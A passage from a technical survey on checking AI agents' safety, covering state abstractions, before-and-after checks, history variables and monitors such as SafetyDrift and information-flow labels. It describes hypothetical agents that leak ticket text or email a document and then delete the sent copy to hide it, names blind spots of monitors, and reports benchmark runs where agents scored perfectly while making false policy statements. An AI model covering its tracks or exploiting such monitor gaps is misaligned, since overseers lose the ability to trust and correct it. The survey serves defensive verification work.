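They don't claim to have solved this. Their scale of safety specifications runs from having none to having one that encodes everything humans might want in every context, with hand-written rules for limited properties in between. They also warn that a measurable proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary circumstances can stop tracking harm once an AI starts optimising the proxy.

An AI that talks to people can affect them in ways that no one knows how to write down. Critics of this approach therefore ask how a model could safely cover every way a person might respond, or how a specification could rule out manipulation. Some add that leaving things out does little to simplify the model, because a single safety variable can depend on almost anything in the world. For instance, whether a client cancels a contract may depend on one sentence in an email, the client's mood and a rival's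 offer.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle people by *nondeterminism*. The model lists each person's possible behaviours without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must establish that the agent is safe under all of them. This works well for the leaked ticket. If the guest might do anything with the text, the only safe policy is to keep it from reaching the guest, and compliance can be checked in a mail log. The method works badly when the agent's job is to write to people. If a recipient might respond to any message in any way, every message has some possible harmful response, so the verifier must reject every message. To let ordinary messages through, an author has to assume something about which messages are harmless, and that assumption is the psychology that the critics said was missing.

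A before-and-after check avoids part of this difficulty because it observes the outcome instead of predicting it. It doesn't require a theory of why a client cancelled a contract if it can read the contract's status, although the cancellation may come weeks after the agent has stopped. A change in someone's opinion may never be recorded, as noted in the last row of the office table. The critics are therefore right about an agent whose main effects are on people's minds. Their objection is much weaker for an agent that files documents or moves calendar entries, provided that the specification states which losses it leaves out.

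*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) claims more broadly that no specification of harm can be complete when something outside the specification determines what harm is. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true verdict on an outcome, harmful or not, and let K be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the verdict is without the specification. The mutual information I(O; K) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O; K) < H(O), so some uncertainty always remains.

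In the proof, O lies outside the specification, so it contains information that K lacks. A perfect specification would need I(O; K) = H(O), which would mean that K determines O completely. Young concludes that these two statements contradict each other.

The opening step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. By definition, I(O; K) = H(O) − H(O | K), where H(O | K) is the uncertainty about O that remains once K is known. The inequality is strict only if some uncertainty remains, and O's lying outside the specification does not guarantee that. Suppose a company counts a run as harmful exactly when ticket text reaches an outside address, which happens in half of all runs. Then H(O) is one bit. The company's decision is external to the checking program, but if K includes a complete mail log, it determines O in every run, so H(O | K) = 0 and the two sides are equal.

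Young's discussion of ambiguity is stronger than the theorem. People attach different meanings to a word like "harm", and Young measures the spread of meanings by its entropy. If three quarters of a company's staff think that a curt cancellation notice harms a client relationship and a quarter do not, the entropy of their verdicts is about 0.81 bits. They have all read the same notice, so recording more facts about it won't produce agreement. The company can choose a rule, and a specification can then capture that rule exactly. But if the company can be wrong about what counts as harm, the specification can be wrong too. For most office tasks, the user's decision is a good enough standard. It isn't for medical triage, Young's main example, because doctors who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether to treat five moderate injuries or one severe one.

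Young also proposes the ratio I(O; K)/H(O) as a score for specifications, and the failure of the proof doesn't affect this proposal. If K consists of the modelled values of an outcome, the ratio equals 1 exactly when no fiber contains both safe and unsafe outcomes that could actually occur. If runs A and B are equally likely, titles and times remove none of the one bit of uncertainty, so they score 0. Adding the list of sent messages raises the score to 1. But the score depends on which outcomes the author thought to include. If the author considers only those two runs, a state model that omits the calendar's sharing settings also scores 1.

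## Deciding how much detail each variable carries

An author who has listed "the attendees of each event" as a variable still has to decide what the checking program should record about them, such as their number, their addresses, or the complete entry in the calendar's database. A coarse variable can have the same value for safe and unsafe outcomes, while a detailed one takes more effort to record and registers harmless changes.

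| What the variable records | Unsafe change it can miss | Harmless change it registers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attendees | The agent swaps one client for another | A colleague joins the meeting |
| Their addresses | The agent marks a required guest as optional | A guest switches to a new address |
| Addresses, roles and replies | The agent rewrites the note in the invitation | A guest accepts the invitation |
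| A checksum of the whole event record | None within the record | The server updates a timestamp |

*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, uses several of these levels of detail. Some of its checks test only whether a file exists, while others compare its checksum or a directory's permissions. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browsing history, to which the testers have added entries from other sites that should remain. If the agent deleted the right number of entries but the wrong ones, a count would not reveal the mistake. A checksum of the history would change after a correct deletion as well as an incorrect one, so a change would not distinguish them. The check therefore has to examine which entries remain.

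Excess detail is easier to correct than missing detail, because changing φ cannot recover a detail that α has discarded. Excess detail causes false alarms only if φ constrains it. For example, under a closed-world rule, a correct cancellation would fail the check if a guest accepted an invitation during the run, but the author can revise φ to ignore replies.

### Contaminated fibers and the overlap

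Mootz and colleagues, whose robot evaluates actions from a compressed code, call a fiber *contaminated* for a given action if the action would be safe in some of the fiber's states and unsafe in others. A before-and-after check evaluates finished runs, so the equivalent of a fiber is a *cell*, the set of runs whose modelled values agree both before and after. A cell is contaminated if it contains both a safe run and an unsafe one. As before, any check on the modelled values is wrong about at least one run in a contaminated cell.

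By itself this doesn't tell an author whether a variable is too coarse to use, since one contaminated cell might contain only a handful of runs. Mootz and colleagues therefore measure the *overlap*, which is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe case. If cell j contains aⱼ safe cases and bⱼ unsafe ones, then

overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

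They prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe cases that a check can reject while rejecting every recorded unsafe case. A check gives one verdict per cell, so it must reject every cell that contains a recorded unsafe case, along with any safe cases in that cell. The overlap is the share of safe cases that fall in these cells, so no check can reject a smaller share. A check that rejects only these cells achieves the minimum.

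Splitting cells can never raise the overlap, because a safe case and an unsafe case that share a smaller cell already shared the larger one.

### An invented example with 1,000 runs

Suppose a reviewer has collected 1,000 runs of the cancellation task, and the 12 March planning meeting is gone after every run. The reviewer inspects each outcome by hand and finds 900 safe and 100 unsafe. In the unsafe runs, the agent also deleted later meetings in the weekly series.

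At first the state model has a single variable, which records whether the number of events in the week of 12 March fell by one. The number fell by one in 680 runs, of which 600 were safe and 80 unsafe. In the other 320 runs, colleagues added or removed their own events in the same week, so the number changed by some other amount or not at all. Of these, 300 were safe and 20 unsafe.

Both cells contain safe and unsafe runs, so the overlap is 100 per cent, and a check must reject all 1,000 runs to avoid accepting an unsafe one. A reviewer would probably write the rule "accept if the number of events fell by one", which accepts 80 of the 100 unsafe runs and rejects 300 of the 900 safe ones.

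The reviewer then adds a second variable, which records whether the rest of the planning series is unchanged.

| Number of events fell by one? | Rest of series unchanged? | Safe runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 580 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 80 |
| No | Yes | 290 | 0 |
| No | No | 10 | 20 |

Only the two cells with a changed series are still contaminated. They contain 20 + 10 = 30 safe runs, so the overlap falls to 30/900, or 3.3 per cent. A check that accepts a run exactly when the rest of the series is unchanged accepts 870 safe runs and no unsafe ones.

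In the remaining 30 safe runs, the user moved a later planning meeting while the agent was working. To distinguish these changes from the agent's deletions, the state model would have to record who made each change. That may not be worth the effort, since a person reviewing the 130 runs the check rejects would find a real problem in 100 of them.

The number of events is now redundant too. Dropping it merges the four cells into two, one with 870 safe runs and no unsafe runs, and the other with 30 safe and 100 unsafe runs. The overlap is still 3.3 per cent. After adding a better variable, an author should therefore check whether the older ones still help separate safe runs from unsafe ones.

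The zeros in the table describe only these 1,000 runs and don't rule out failures in later ones. When a sample of n cases contains no failures, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 870 accepted runs, that is about 0.3 per cent, if later runs resemble the sample. The limit covers only harms the reviewer would have noticed during the inspection.

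Very fine variables make the overlap meaningless. If the state model contains the exact text of every message, hardly any two runs share a cell, so the overlap is close to zero even if the text has nothing to do with the harm. Mootz and colleagues had this problem because no two recorded situations produced exactly the same code, so they grouped similar codes and compared different kinds of code only when they had the same number of groups. In *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) propose using hypothesis tests to choose how finely to group when data are limited.

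### Three ways to train an encoder

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of producing a robot's code. The robot is a simulated ball that a planning program pushes through a U-shaped maze containing a randomly placed block. It senses its position and speed, but can detect the block only in camera images. An encoder turns this data into the code. The ball brakes whenever the safety filter rejects an action, and an action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or the braking that follows.

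The *planner code* comes from an encoder trained only to support the robot's predictions of what happens next. The *jointly trained code* comes from the same kind of encoder, also trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe. The *safety code* comes from a separate encoder trained on those labels alone. For each code, Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of filter and set its threshold to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

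They also built 600 scene pairs of the kind described earlier, in which moving the block turns a safe action into an unsafe one.

| | Planner code | Jointly trained code | Safety code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs that share a cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs that the filter judges correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
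| Unsafe actions accepted, where the block is the danger | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals that the robot reaches | 39% | 32% | 72% |

With no filter, the robot also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 37 per cent of its attempts ended in a collision with a wall and 11 per cent in a collision with the block. The filter on the safety code cut these to 6 and 1 per cent. The other two filters allowed even fewer collisions with walls, largely because they often stopped the robot altogether.

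The safety code was the most useful for judging safety even though it was the shortest, with 20 numbers compared with 192 in each of the other two. All three encoders received images showing the block, but the planner code contained almost no information about it. This result is encouraging for people writing specifications, because a few variables chosen for the harms at stake can work better than a long record designed for another purpose, such as the full schema of a calendar database.

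The filters on the planner and jointly trained codes refused far fewer safe actions than the codes' overlaps of over 90 per cent would suggest. The overlap limits checks that give one verdict per cell, but these filters read the code itself and could distinguish cases within a cell. They could not recover information the encoder had dropped. On the planner code, the filter gave the same verdict for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116.

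An overall error rate can hide this kind of failure. All three filters accepted about 2 per cent of unsafe actions, as intended, but the filter on the planner code accepted 15 per cent of the unsafe actions in which the block was the danger. Similarly, if leaks are rare, a check on an office agent could catch 98 per cent of all unsafe runs and still miss every leaked ticket.

The overlap also depends on how finely the analyst groups the codes. With 50 groups instead of 100, the overlap of the safety code was 52 to 54 per cent, and with 200 groups it was 37 per cent. It stayed well below the overlap of the other codes at each setting. Mootz and colleagues also tried a filter that blocks exactly the cells in which they had recorded an unsafe action. With the safety code, this filter let through slightly more than 1 per cent of unsafe actions on new data, though it was built to let through none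 in the original data. All these results come from one maze and one prediction model.

The office equivalent of an encoder is a program that summarises text before it is checked. An author who doesn't want to store every email might have a language model write a one-line summary of each. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify their own memory and skills, warns that a summary can keep a statement while dropping its source or the limits on its use. "Explained the cancellation to two guests" is an accurate summary of run B's email, but it omits that some of the text came from an internal ticket. A yes-or-no variable for "contains text from a ticket" would catch the leak, even though it carries much less information than the summary. The program that computes this variable must reliably detect ticket text, even when the agent has reworded it.

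### When harm comes in degrees

The overlap treats every case as simply safe or unsafe. An earlier measure, the *fiber defect*, suits harms that vary in size. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, give each full state x a safety score h(x), which is zero or more when the state is safe. For each set of modelled values z, they pick one reference state x_z from its fiber. The fiber defect is the furthest that the score can fall below the reference within that fiber:

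D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)], taken over all states x in the fiber that the system can reach.

Every reachable state in the fiber then satisfies h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z), so a check that relies on the reference state x_z needs a safety margin of D(z).

Suppose that cancelling a meeting also cancels a paid room, and that the user will accept a fee of up to €50. The score is h = 50 − fee. If the state model records only "booking cancelled", and the fee can be anything from €0 to €80, the states in the fiber have scores from 50 down to −30. With a fee of €20 as the reference, h(x_z) = 30 and the defect D(z) is 60, which guarantees only that h is at least −30. If the venue could charge any amount, the defect would be infinite and no margin would be enough.

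Recording the exact fee would solve this, but so would a variable with two values, "up to €50" and "over €50". The ranges need a boundary where outcomes turn from safe to unsafe, but can otherwise be as broad as the author likes. However, such a variable is tied to one limit. If the user later lowers the limit to €30, the reviewer can't tell which stored runs marked "up to €50" exceeded the new limit, as they could with exact fees.

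A model's quality is usually measured by how well it predicts its own variables, but this doesn't measure the fiber defect. Mootz and colleagues show this with a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay on its track. If the code contains only the pole's angle and speed, two runs can produce identical codes throughout while one cart leaves the left end of the track and the other leaves the right. Leaving out the cart's position doesn't make a model of the code any less accurate.

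They then trained 30 encoders with no added requirement and 30 to keep the cart's position recoverable from the code. On a scale where the score is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its edge, the median estimated defect was 0.80 for the first group and 0.03 for the second. Prediction errors were on average slightly larger for the encoders that kept the position, so choosing between the groups by prediction error would have favoured the one with the larger defect.

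If the score can only be "safe" or "unsafe", every contaminated fiber has the same defect, whether it contains one unsafe state or thousands. Because the defect then can't be used to rank codes, the later paper counts cases instead.

### Detail that preserves reward

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by collecting rewards, has its own theory of which states a designer can merge. The theory comes with proofs, so a specification author might hope to borrow it. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, define five kinds of merging according to what each preserves. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model with states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The five kinds preserve:

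- the immediate reward of each action and the probabilities of what follows
- the total future reward of each action, whatever policy the program follows afterwards
- the total future reward of each action, if the program acts optimally afterwards
- the best action and its total future reward
- the best action only.

According to Walsh, Li and Littman's summary in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, planning over merged states still yields an optimal policy for the original problem under every kind of merging except the last.

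"Optimal" here means that the policy earns the most reward, so merging states can hide a harm that doesn't affect reward. Walsh and colleagues give a non-safety example in which a program moves around a grid. The state consists of two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action adds one to the counter for a fixed penalty, and the counter's value never affects any later reward. They apply three of the five kinds of merging. Preserving the optimal future reward of each action keeps the coordinates and the colour, preserving the best action and its reward keeps only the coordinates, and preserving the best action alone keeps a single coordinate. All three drop the counter. If the counter had recorded the number of emails sent to clients, a state with five emails sent would have merged with an otherwise identical state with none.

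Adding a penalty for the harm doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the reward falls by 100 at the moment the agent emails an outside guest. Once runs A and B have ended, neither can gain or lose more reward, so all five kinds allow their post-states to merge. These methods preserve the information a program needs to decide what to do next, whereas the result of a before-and-after check must depend on what the agent has already done.

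A pre-state can also lose important details. Suppose one meeting includes outside guests and another includes only colleagues, and the best action in both cases is to cancel without sending an explanation. If that action also earns the same reward in both, then preserving only the best action and its reward would merge the two pre-states. But mistakenly sending an explanation does harm only when there are outside guests. A safety check is for agents that don't take the best action, so the pre-state needs to keep the details that determine which actions are harmful.

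Few states match exactly in practice, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies merging states that are approximately equivalent. Such merging suits a designer who can tolerate a small loss of reward, but it is risky when harm is rare. If sending a certain message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 100, the expected loss is only 0.1. A method that ignores differences in expected loss below 0.5 could merge a state where that message is dangerous with one where it is harmless.

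### Abstractions that carry a proof to the real system

Checking a finished run shows only whether that run violated the specification. To prove that no run can violate it, an analyst needs a model of everything the agent and its tools might do, and usually has to simplify that model before a computer can search it. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003) explains when a proof about the simplified model also holds for the detailed one.

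Their method sorts the detailed states into groups and treats each group as one abstract state. The abstract model has a step from group G to group H whenever some detailed state in G has a step to one in H. This model is an *over-approximation* because it has a counterpart for every sequence of steps in the detailed model and may also contain sequences that could never happen. If no abstract sequence violates the specification, no detailed sequence does either.

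The proof also requires that no group be contaminated with respect to any basic statement that the specification uses. For example, if the specification mentions "a guest has received ticket text", no group may contain both a state in which this is true and one in which it is false. This condition does not protect against harms that the specification leaves out.

A violation in the abstract model may not occur in the real system. Clarke and colleagues call such a false alarm a *spurious counterexample* and give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If an analyst merges green and yellow into "go", the abstract model has a step from "go" to "go", because green leads to yellow. The model therefore allows the light to stay on "go" forever, so the requirement that the light always turns red again appears to fail, although the actual light meets it.

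Over-approximation can prove only requirements about every possible sequence, such as "the agent never emails a guest". It can't prove that the agent is able to finish its task, because the sequence in which it succeeds might be one that could never happen.

For an office agent, the model's tool descriptions determine whether it is an over-approximation. The earlier description of the delete operation listed only "event removed" and left out the notices to invitees, so a proof based on it would not carry over to the real system. "Event removed, and any invitee may receive a notice" is less precise but safe to use. The verifier OpenJML similarly assumes that a method with no modifies clause may change anything.

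Test runs have the opposite bias because they show only part of what the agent might do. A violation in a test is real, but a thousand passing runs can't rule out a violation in the next one.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies over-approximation to agents that set their own intermediate goals. Before allowing such a goal, its check examines a set of continuations that includes every one that could happen and may include some that couldn't. If the whole set is safe, every continuation that could happen is safe. If some are unsafe, the goal's safety remains undecided until someone shows that one of those could happen. A more precise set may exclude impossible continuations that were blocking approval, but precision alone can't prove that an unsafe continuation could happen.

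### Refining an abstraction from its false alarms

Clarke and colleagues use spurious counterexamples to decide where a model needs more detail. Their procedure, *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, starts coarse and adds detail only where a false alarm calls for it:

1. Sort the detailed states into groups, and keep two states apart if they differ on a basic statement in the specification or on a condition in the program.
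2. Search the abstract model for a violation. If there is none, the detailed model meets the specification and the procedure stops.
3. If there is a violation, trace it through the detailed model. If some detailed sequence follows the same path, report a real error and stop.
4. If no detailed sequence does, find the group where the trace breaks off, split it so that this violation disappears, and return to step 2.

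They illustrate steps 3 and 4 with twelve detailed states in four groups: 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12. The search finds a path through all four groups in order. In the detailed model, this path can start from states 1, 2 or 3 and reach 4, 5 or 6, but the only state it can reach in the third group is 9, which has no step into the fourth. The abstract model includes a step from the third group to the fourth because state 7 has one, but no real sequence reaches state 7. Putting 7 and 9 in separate groups removes the false alarm.

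State 8 is neither reachable nor connected to the fourth group, so it can go in either new group. When groups combine several variables, where these irrelevant states go affects how many new groups the split creates. Finding the split with the fewest groups is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every input. Clarke and colleagues use a faster method that always removes the false alarm but may create more groups than necessary.

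The new tool found a subtle error in a real Fujitsu chip design with about 350 variables, a design that two existing tools could not verify. It simplified 144 of the variables and needed only three rounds of refinement.

An analyst can follow the same procedure by hand. Suppose a detailed model of the calendar records every date on which the planning meeting is scheduled, while the abstract model has only "intact" and "altered". The analyst wants to prove that an agent never deletes two meetings. The abstract model allows a step from "altered" to "altered", so it can't rule out a second deletion. If tracing this path in the detailed model shows that the agent always stops after one deletion, the analyst would split "altered" into "one date missing" and "several dates missing", and would have no reason to record the meeting's title or room.

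Refinement can split groups only along variables that the detailed model already contains. If that model has no variable for email, runs A and B have the same post-state in it, so no split can separate them. This restriction also guarantees that the procedure ends, because a finite model allows only finitely many splits.

The procedure also would not look for the missing variable, because it adds detail only after a false alarm, and a missing email variable causes a false acceptance. The search finds no violation, so the procedure stops at step 2 and correctly reports that the detailed model meets the specification. Clarke and colleagues prove that the final abstract model meets the specification exactly when the detailed model does. But whether the detailed model includes the outbox depends on the person who wrote it.

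## Recording effects that the final state does not show

A state model can include every file, folder and mailbox in a company and still miss a harm, because some events leave no trace in any of them. Suppose the user asks the agent to move a price list into the sales team's shared folder. In run C, the agent moves the file and stops. In run D, it moves the file, emails a copy to a guest at the client firm, and then permanently deletes the message from the sent folder.

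| | After run C | After run D |
|---|---|---|
| Price list | in the shared folder | in the shared folder |
| Sent folder | no new message | no new message |
| Guest's mailbox | no price list | price list |

The guest's mailbox belongs to another company, so the checking program can't read it. Everything else in the table is the same after both runs, so recording the sent folder in more detail would not help.

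### History variables

The reviewer can solve this by adding a history variable, which records a past event in the present state. Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, date these variables to at least the 1970s and note that people sometimes called them "ghost" variables. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, use them to prove that a detailed design meets a specification when the specification refers to past events that the design's state no longer records.

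Lamport and Merz describe a server that receives whole numbers one at a time. It answers "Hi" if a number is the largest so far, "Lo" if it is the smallest, "Both" if it is both and "None" if it is neither. One version of the server stores every number it has received, while another stores only the smallest and the largest. The two versions give the same answers, but the second stores 1 and 5 whether it has received {1, 5} or {1, 3, 5}. To recover the full set, an analyst adds a history variable to the second version to record each number as it arrives. This variable may depend on the rest of the system but must not affect it.

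For the price list, let H be the set of pairs (recipient, document) that records who has received what. It changes by one rule:

- When the mail server delivers document d to recipient r, H becomes H ∪ {(r, d)}.
- Every other event leaves H as it was.

The reviewer then adds H(s′) = H(s) to φ. Run C passes, but Run D fails because H(s′) contains the extra pair (guest, price list), which remains even after the sent message is deleted. If the user had allowed some deliveries, φ would instead require every new pair to be on the permitted list.

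A history variable in a proof exists only on paper, but checking an agent requires a real record that the agent can't edit. The mail server's log would work if only an administrator can change it. Ideally, the agent can't read the log either, since knowing its contents might change how the agent behaves.

If H were a complete log, a before-and-after check could express any condition on the events of a single run, including their order. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a policy that forbids a system to write to the network after reading a file. Two yes-or-no variables, "has read" and "has written", can't express this policy, because both end up "yes" whichever event came first. The specification needs a third variable that becomes "yes" when the agent writes to the network while "has read" is already "yes".

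### Events that usually need a record

| Event | How the final state can hide it | History variable |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a message | It deletes its copy | Recipient and text of each message |
| The agent reads data | Reading changes nothing | Each record the agent opened |
| The agent spends money | A refund restores the balance | Total paid out, before refunds |
| The agent holds a permission for a time | It gives the permission up before it stops | Each permission, with start and end times |
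| The agent instructs another agent | The other agent acts after the check | Recipient, text and any permissions passed on |

An agent can reach the right answer using data it was not authorised to open. *GroundEval* (2026) calls such an answer "state-invalid correct". Reads are easy to overlook, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark that looks for unauthorised writes in the record of tool calls, does not check reads.

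Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, build this distinction into their model of an agent. Only writes change the environment, while messages accumulate in a separate history. They re-examined runs that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, had counted as successes. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27 to 78 per cent contained a violation, such as a false statement about company policy. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations of procedure in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a later version of the benchmark. These figures are not rates of harm. The violations in *Willful Disobedience* include writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, and a language model judged the runs in the study by Cao and colleagues.

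A history variable can carry over from one run to the next. If the pre-state includes the number of outside emails already sent this month, φ can limit the monthly total as well as the number sent in each run.

### SafetyDrift

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, summarise an agent's whole history in three variables:

- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has read: none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials.
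- Tool escalation is the most powerful kind of tool it has used: reading, writing files, running code or using the network.
- Reversibility is whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

Together these allow 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 states. If the state is (d, t, r) and the next action has values (d′, t′, r′), the new state is

(max(d, d′), max(t, t′), r′),

so data exposure and tool escalation never decrease. Twelve rules then assign each state one of five risk levels, from "safe" through "mild", "elevated" and "critical" to "violated". For example, a state with sensitive data, network use and an irreversible action counts as violated.

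Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet 357 times on 40 simulated office and technical tasks. From most of these runs, they estimated how often an agent moves between risk levels in each category of task. In communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5 per cent from any level.

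They used these estimates to build a monitor that warns of violations in advance, and tested it on 72 other runs. It caught 36 of the 38 runs with violations (94.7 per cent), on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 4 of the 34 safe runs (11.8 per cent). A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 per cent of the runs with violations and wrongly flagged 38.2 per cent of the safe runs.

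The monitor also receives the category of each task, which may explain much of its success. Across all 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A rule that ignored the three variables and flagged every communication and data-handling run would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97 per cent) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12 per cent). The monitor's scores are therefore weak evidence that the three variables are well chosen.

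The published rules also show what the variables can't express:

- *Order.* Suppose an agent emails a public notice, then reads a salary file, then permanently deletes a temporary file. Its state is sensitive, network and irreversible, which counts as violated, just as if it had emailed the salary file.
- *Content.* If the ticket in run B counts as internal data, quoting it to outside guests is only "mild". An agent that read the ticket and then sent a plain cancellation notice would get the same rating.
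- *Other kinds of harm.* An agent that permanently deletes every public document the company has is "safe", because the rules look mainly for leaks.

Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their program can detect when an agent calls the email tool after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed that data from the message first. Some of the "violations" it labels may therefore be harmless. The detection rate measures how well the monitor predicts these labels, whether or not they are correct.

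### Describing states or describing events

A specification can also describe events directly, without turning them into state variables. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, compare the two approaches without choosing between them. They observe that state-based methods have good software tools, and that people discussing agent reliability tend to give examples that suit states, such as who may open a file or how many sub-agents may exist.

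Barke and Murali's example of where states work badly is a coding agent that starts several sub-agents to reorganise related functions in a program. The sub-agents may visit and change the code in different orders, so it is hard to find a single abstract state with a condition that holds throughout the work. Barke and Murali suggest a shared log in which each sub-agent records its changes, arranged according to which functions call which.

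The same run can produce different logs, depending on when each event is recorded. Suppose the rule is that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. An agent acquires a file and hands it to a sub-agent, which acquires it to make edits. The run satisfies the rule if the log records the parent's release before the sub-agent starts, but violates it if the log records the release after the sub-agent finishes. The specification's author therefore has to define when each event enters the log.

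Logs can also be incomplete. In another of their examples, an agent reads an email, leaks a password and then replies to the email. If the log covers only reading and sending email, it omits the leak, and the run satisfies a rule about when to reply.

A before-and-after check avoids part of the problem with sub-agents because it doesn't need a condition that holds while they are still working. But it needs history variables that several sub-agents can update at once. Sets and totals work well because adding two deliveries to H, or two payments to a total, gives the same result in either order. SafetyDrift's reversibility variable keeps only the latest value, so that value would depend on which sub-agent acted last.

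### What the customer was told

Some requirements concern the meaning of a message, which no database field records. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test in which a customer asks a travel agent for a quiet hotel room. After the run, the booking must contain the request and the support ticket must be marked solved. The agent must also have told the customer that a quiet room is subject to availability, and it could phrase this in many ways.

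ThinkingBox checks the records by comparing a hash of the final database with a hash of the expected one. It then uses a language model to check only whether the agent's response says that the preference is subject to availability. The result is a yes-or-no history variable, "the customer received the warning". The model can be wrong, but a reviewer can check its answer to this narrow question by hand much more easily than a judgment of whether the agent behaved well.

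Microsoft's test does not constrain the sequence of tool calls, but some steps matter even when they don't change the final state. An agent that also opened another customer's booking would leave the same final database, so a test that forbids this needs a record of what the agent read.

### Influence shows only when runs are compared

History variables can't show whether secret data influenced what the agent did, which is important for judging leaks. Suppose the user asks two agents to offer the client a meeting on Tuesday or Thursday, and both read the internal ticket about the product fault. Agent P always offers Thursday. Agent Q offers Thursday if the fault is still open and Tuesday if it is fixed, so a client who knew this could tell from the day offered whether the fault was fixed.

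If the fault is open, both agents read the same ticket and send the same message. Any variable computed from the events of that run has the same value for P and Q, although only Q leaks. To tell them apart, a tester has to know what each agent would have done if the ticket had contained something else.

Clarkson and Schneider explain this in general terms. A *trace* is the sequence of states in one run, and a *trace property* is a set of permitted traces, so each run passes or fails by itself. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted sets of traces, so it judges all of a system's possible runs together. The rule against writing to the network after reading a file is a trace property. *Noninterference*, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders observe, is a hyperproperty. For an agent that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, it requires

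output(x, h₁) = output(x, h₂)

for all public inputs x and all secrets h₁ and h₂.

The distinction also matters when somebody updates an agent. If an update only removes some of the runs an agent might produce, a trace property that held before the update still holds, but a hyperproperty may not. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system chooses freely whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If a programmer restricts it to the third choice, it reveals the secret every time.

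Testers can check whether a piece of information influenced an agent by running the agent twice and changing only that information. *CascadeLedger* (2026), a method for auditing systems that combine several language models, replays a run with the same visible inputs and random seed but changes one hidden field. If the system acts differently before it has legitimately received that field, the field must have influenced it, even if the log shows no access. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) demonstrates a leak by giving an agent the same malicious email in two runs with different account numbers. The agent requests a different web address in each run, and each address contains that run's account number.

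Two runs that differ only in the secret can prove a leak if their outputs differ, but matching outputs show only that those two secrets made no difference in that situation. If the tester can't fix the random seed, the outputs may also differ by chance, so the tester has to repeat each run many times and compare how often each output occurs.

### Provenance labels

A cautious substitute is to record where data came from. A *provenance label* is a tag that gives a piece of data's source or confidentiality level. When a language model produces text, the text receives the labels of everything the model read. The label is a history variable, and φ can require that no message with the label "ticket" goes to an outside address. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, FIDES. Microsoft (2026) has added FIDES to its Agent Framework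 as an experimental feature that checks labels before a sensitive tool runs.

This rule blocks agent Q's message because Q read the ticket. It also blocks agent P's message, which is a false alarm. SafetyDrift's data exposure variable works like a very coarse label, since it gives a whole run the sensitivity of the most sensitive thing the agent read.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, studied calls to language models in open-source programs from 2,103 groups of related repositories and found that 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs did not affect the output. Merging all the inputs' labels is therefore wrong for about one input in eight in a single call, and the unnecessary labels pass to every later step that uses the output. This accumulation is called *label creep*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes its end point, where all data is labelled "everything" and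 the labels are useless.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents that keep every label they encounter. Labels spread less when agents could pass data directly to one another and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools. Even the best arrangement did not stop the spread, so the researchers conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels (*declassification*).

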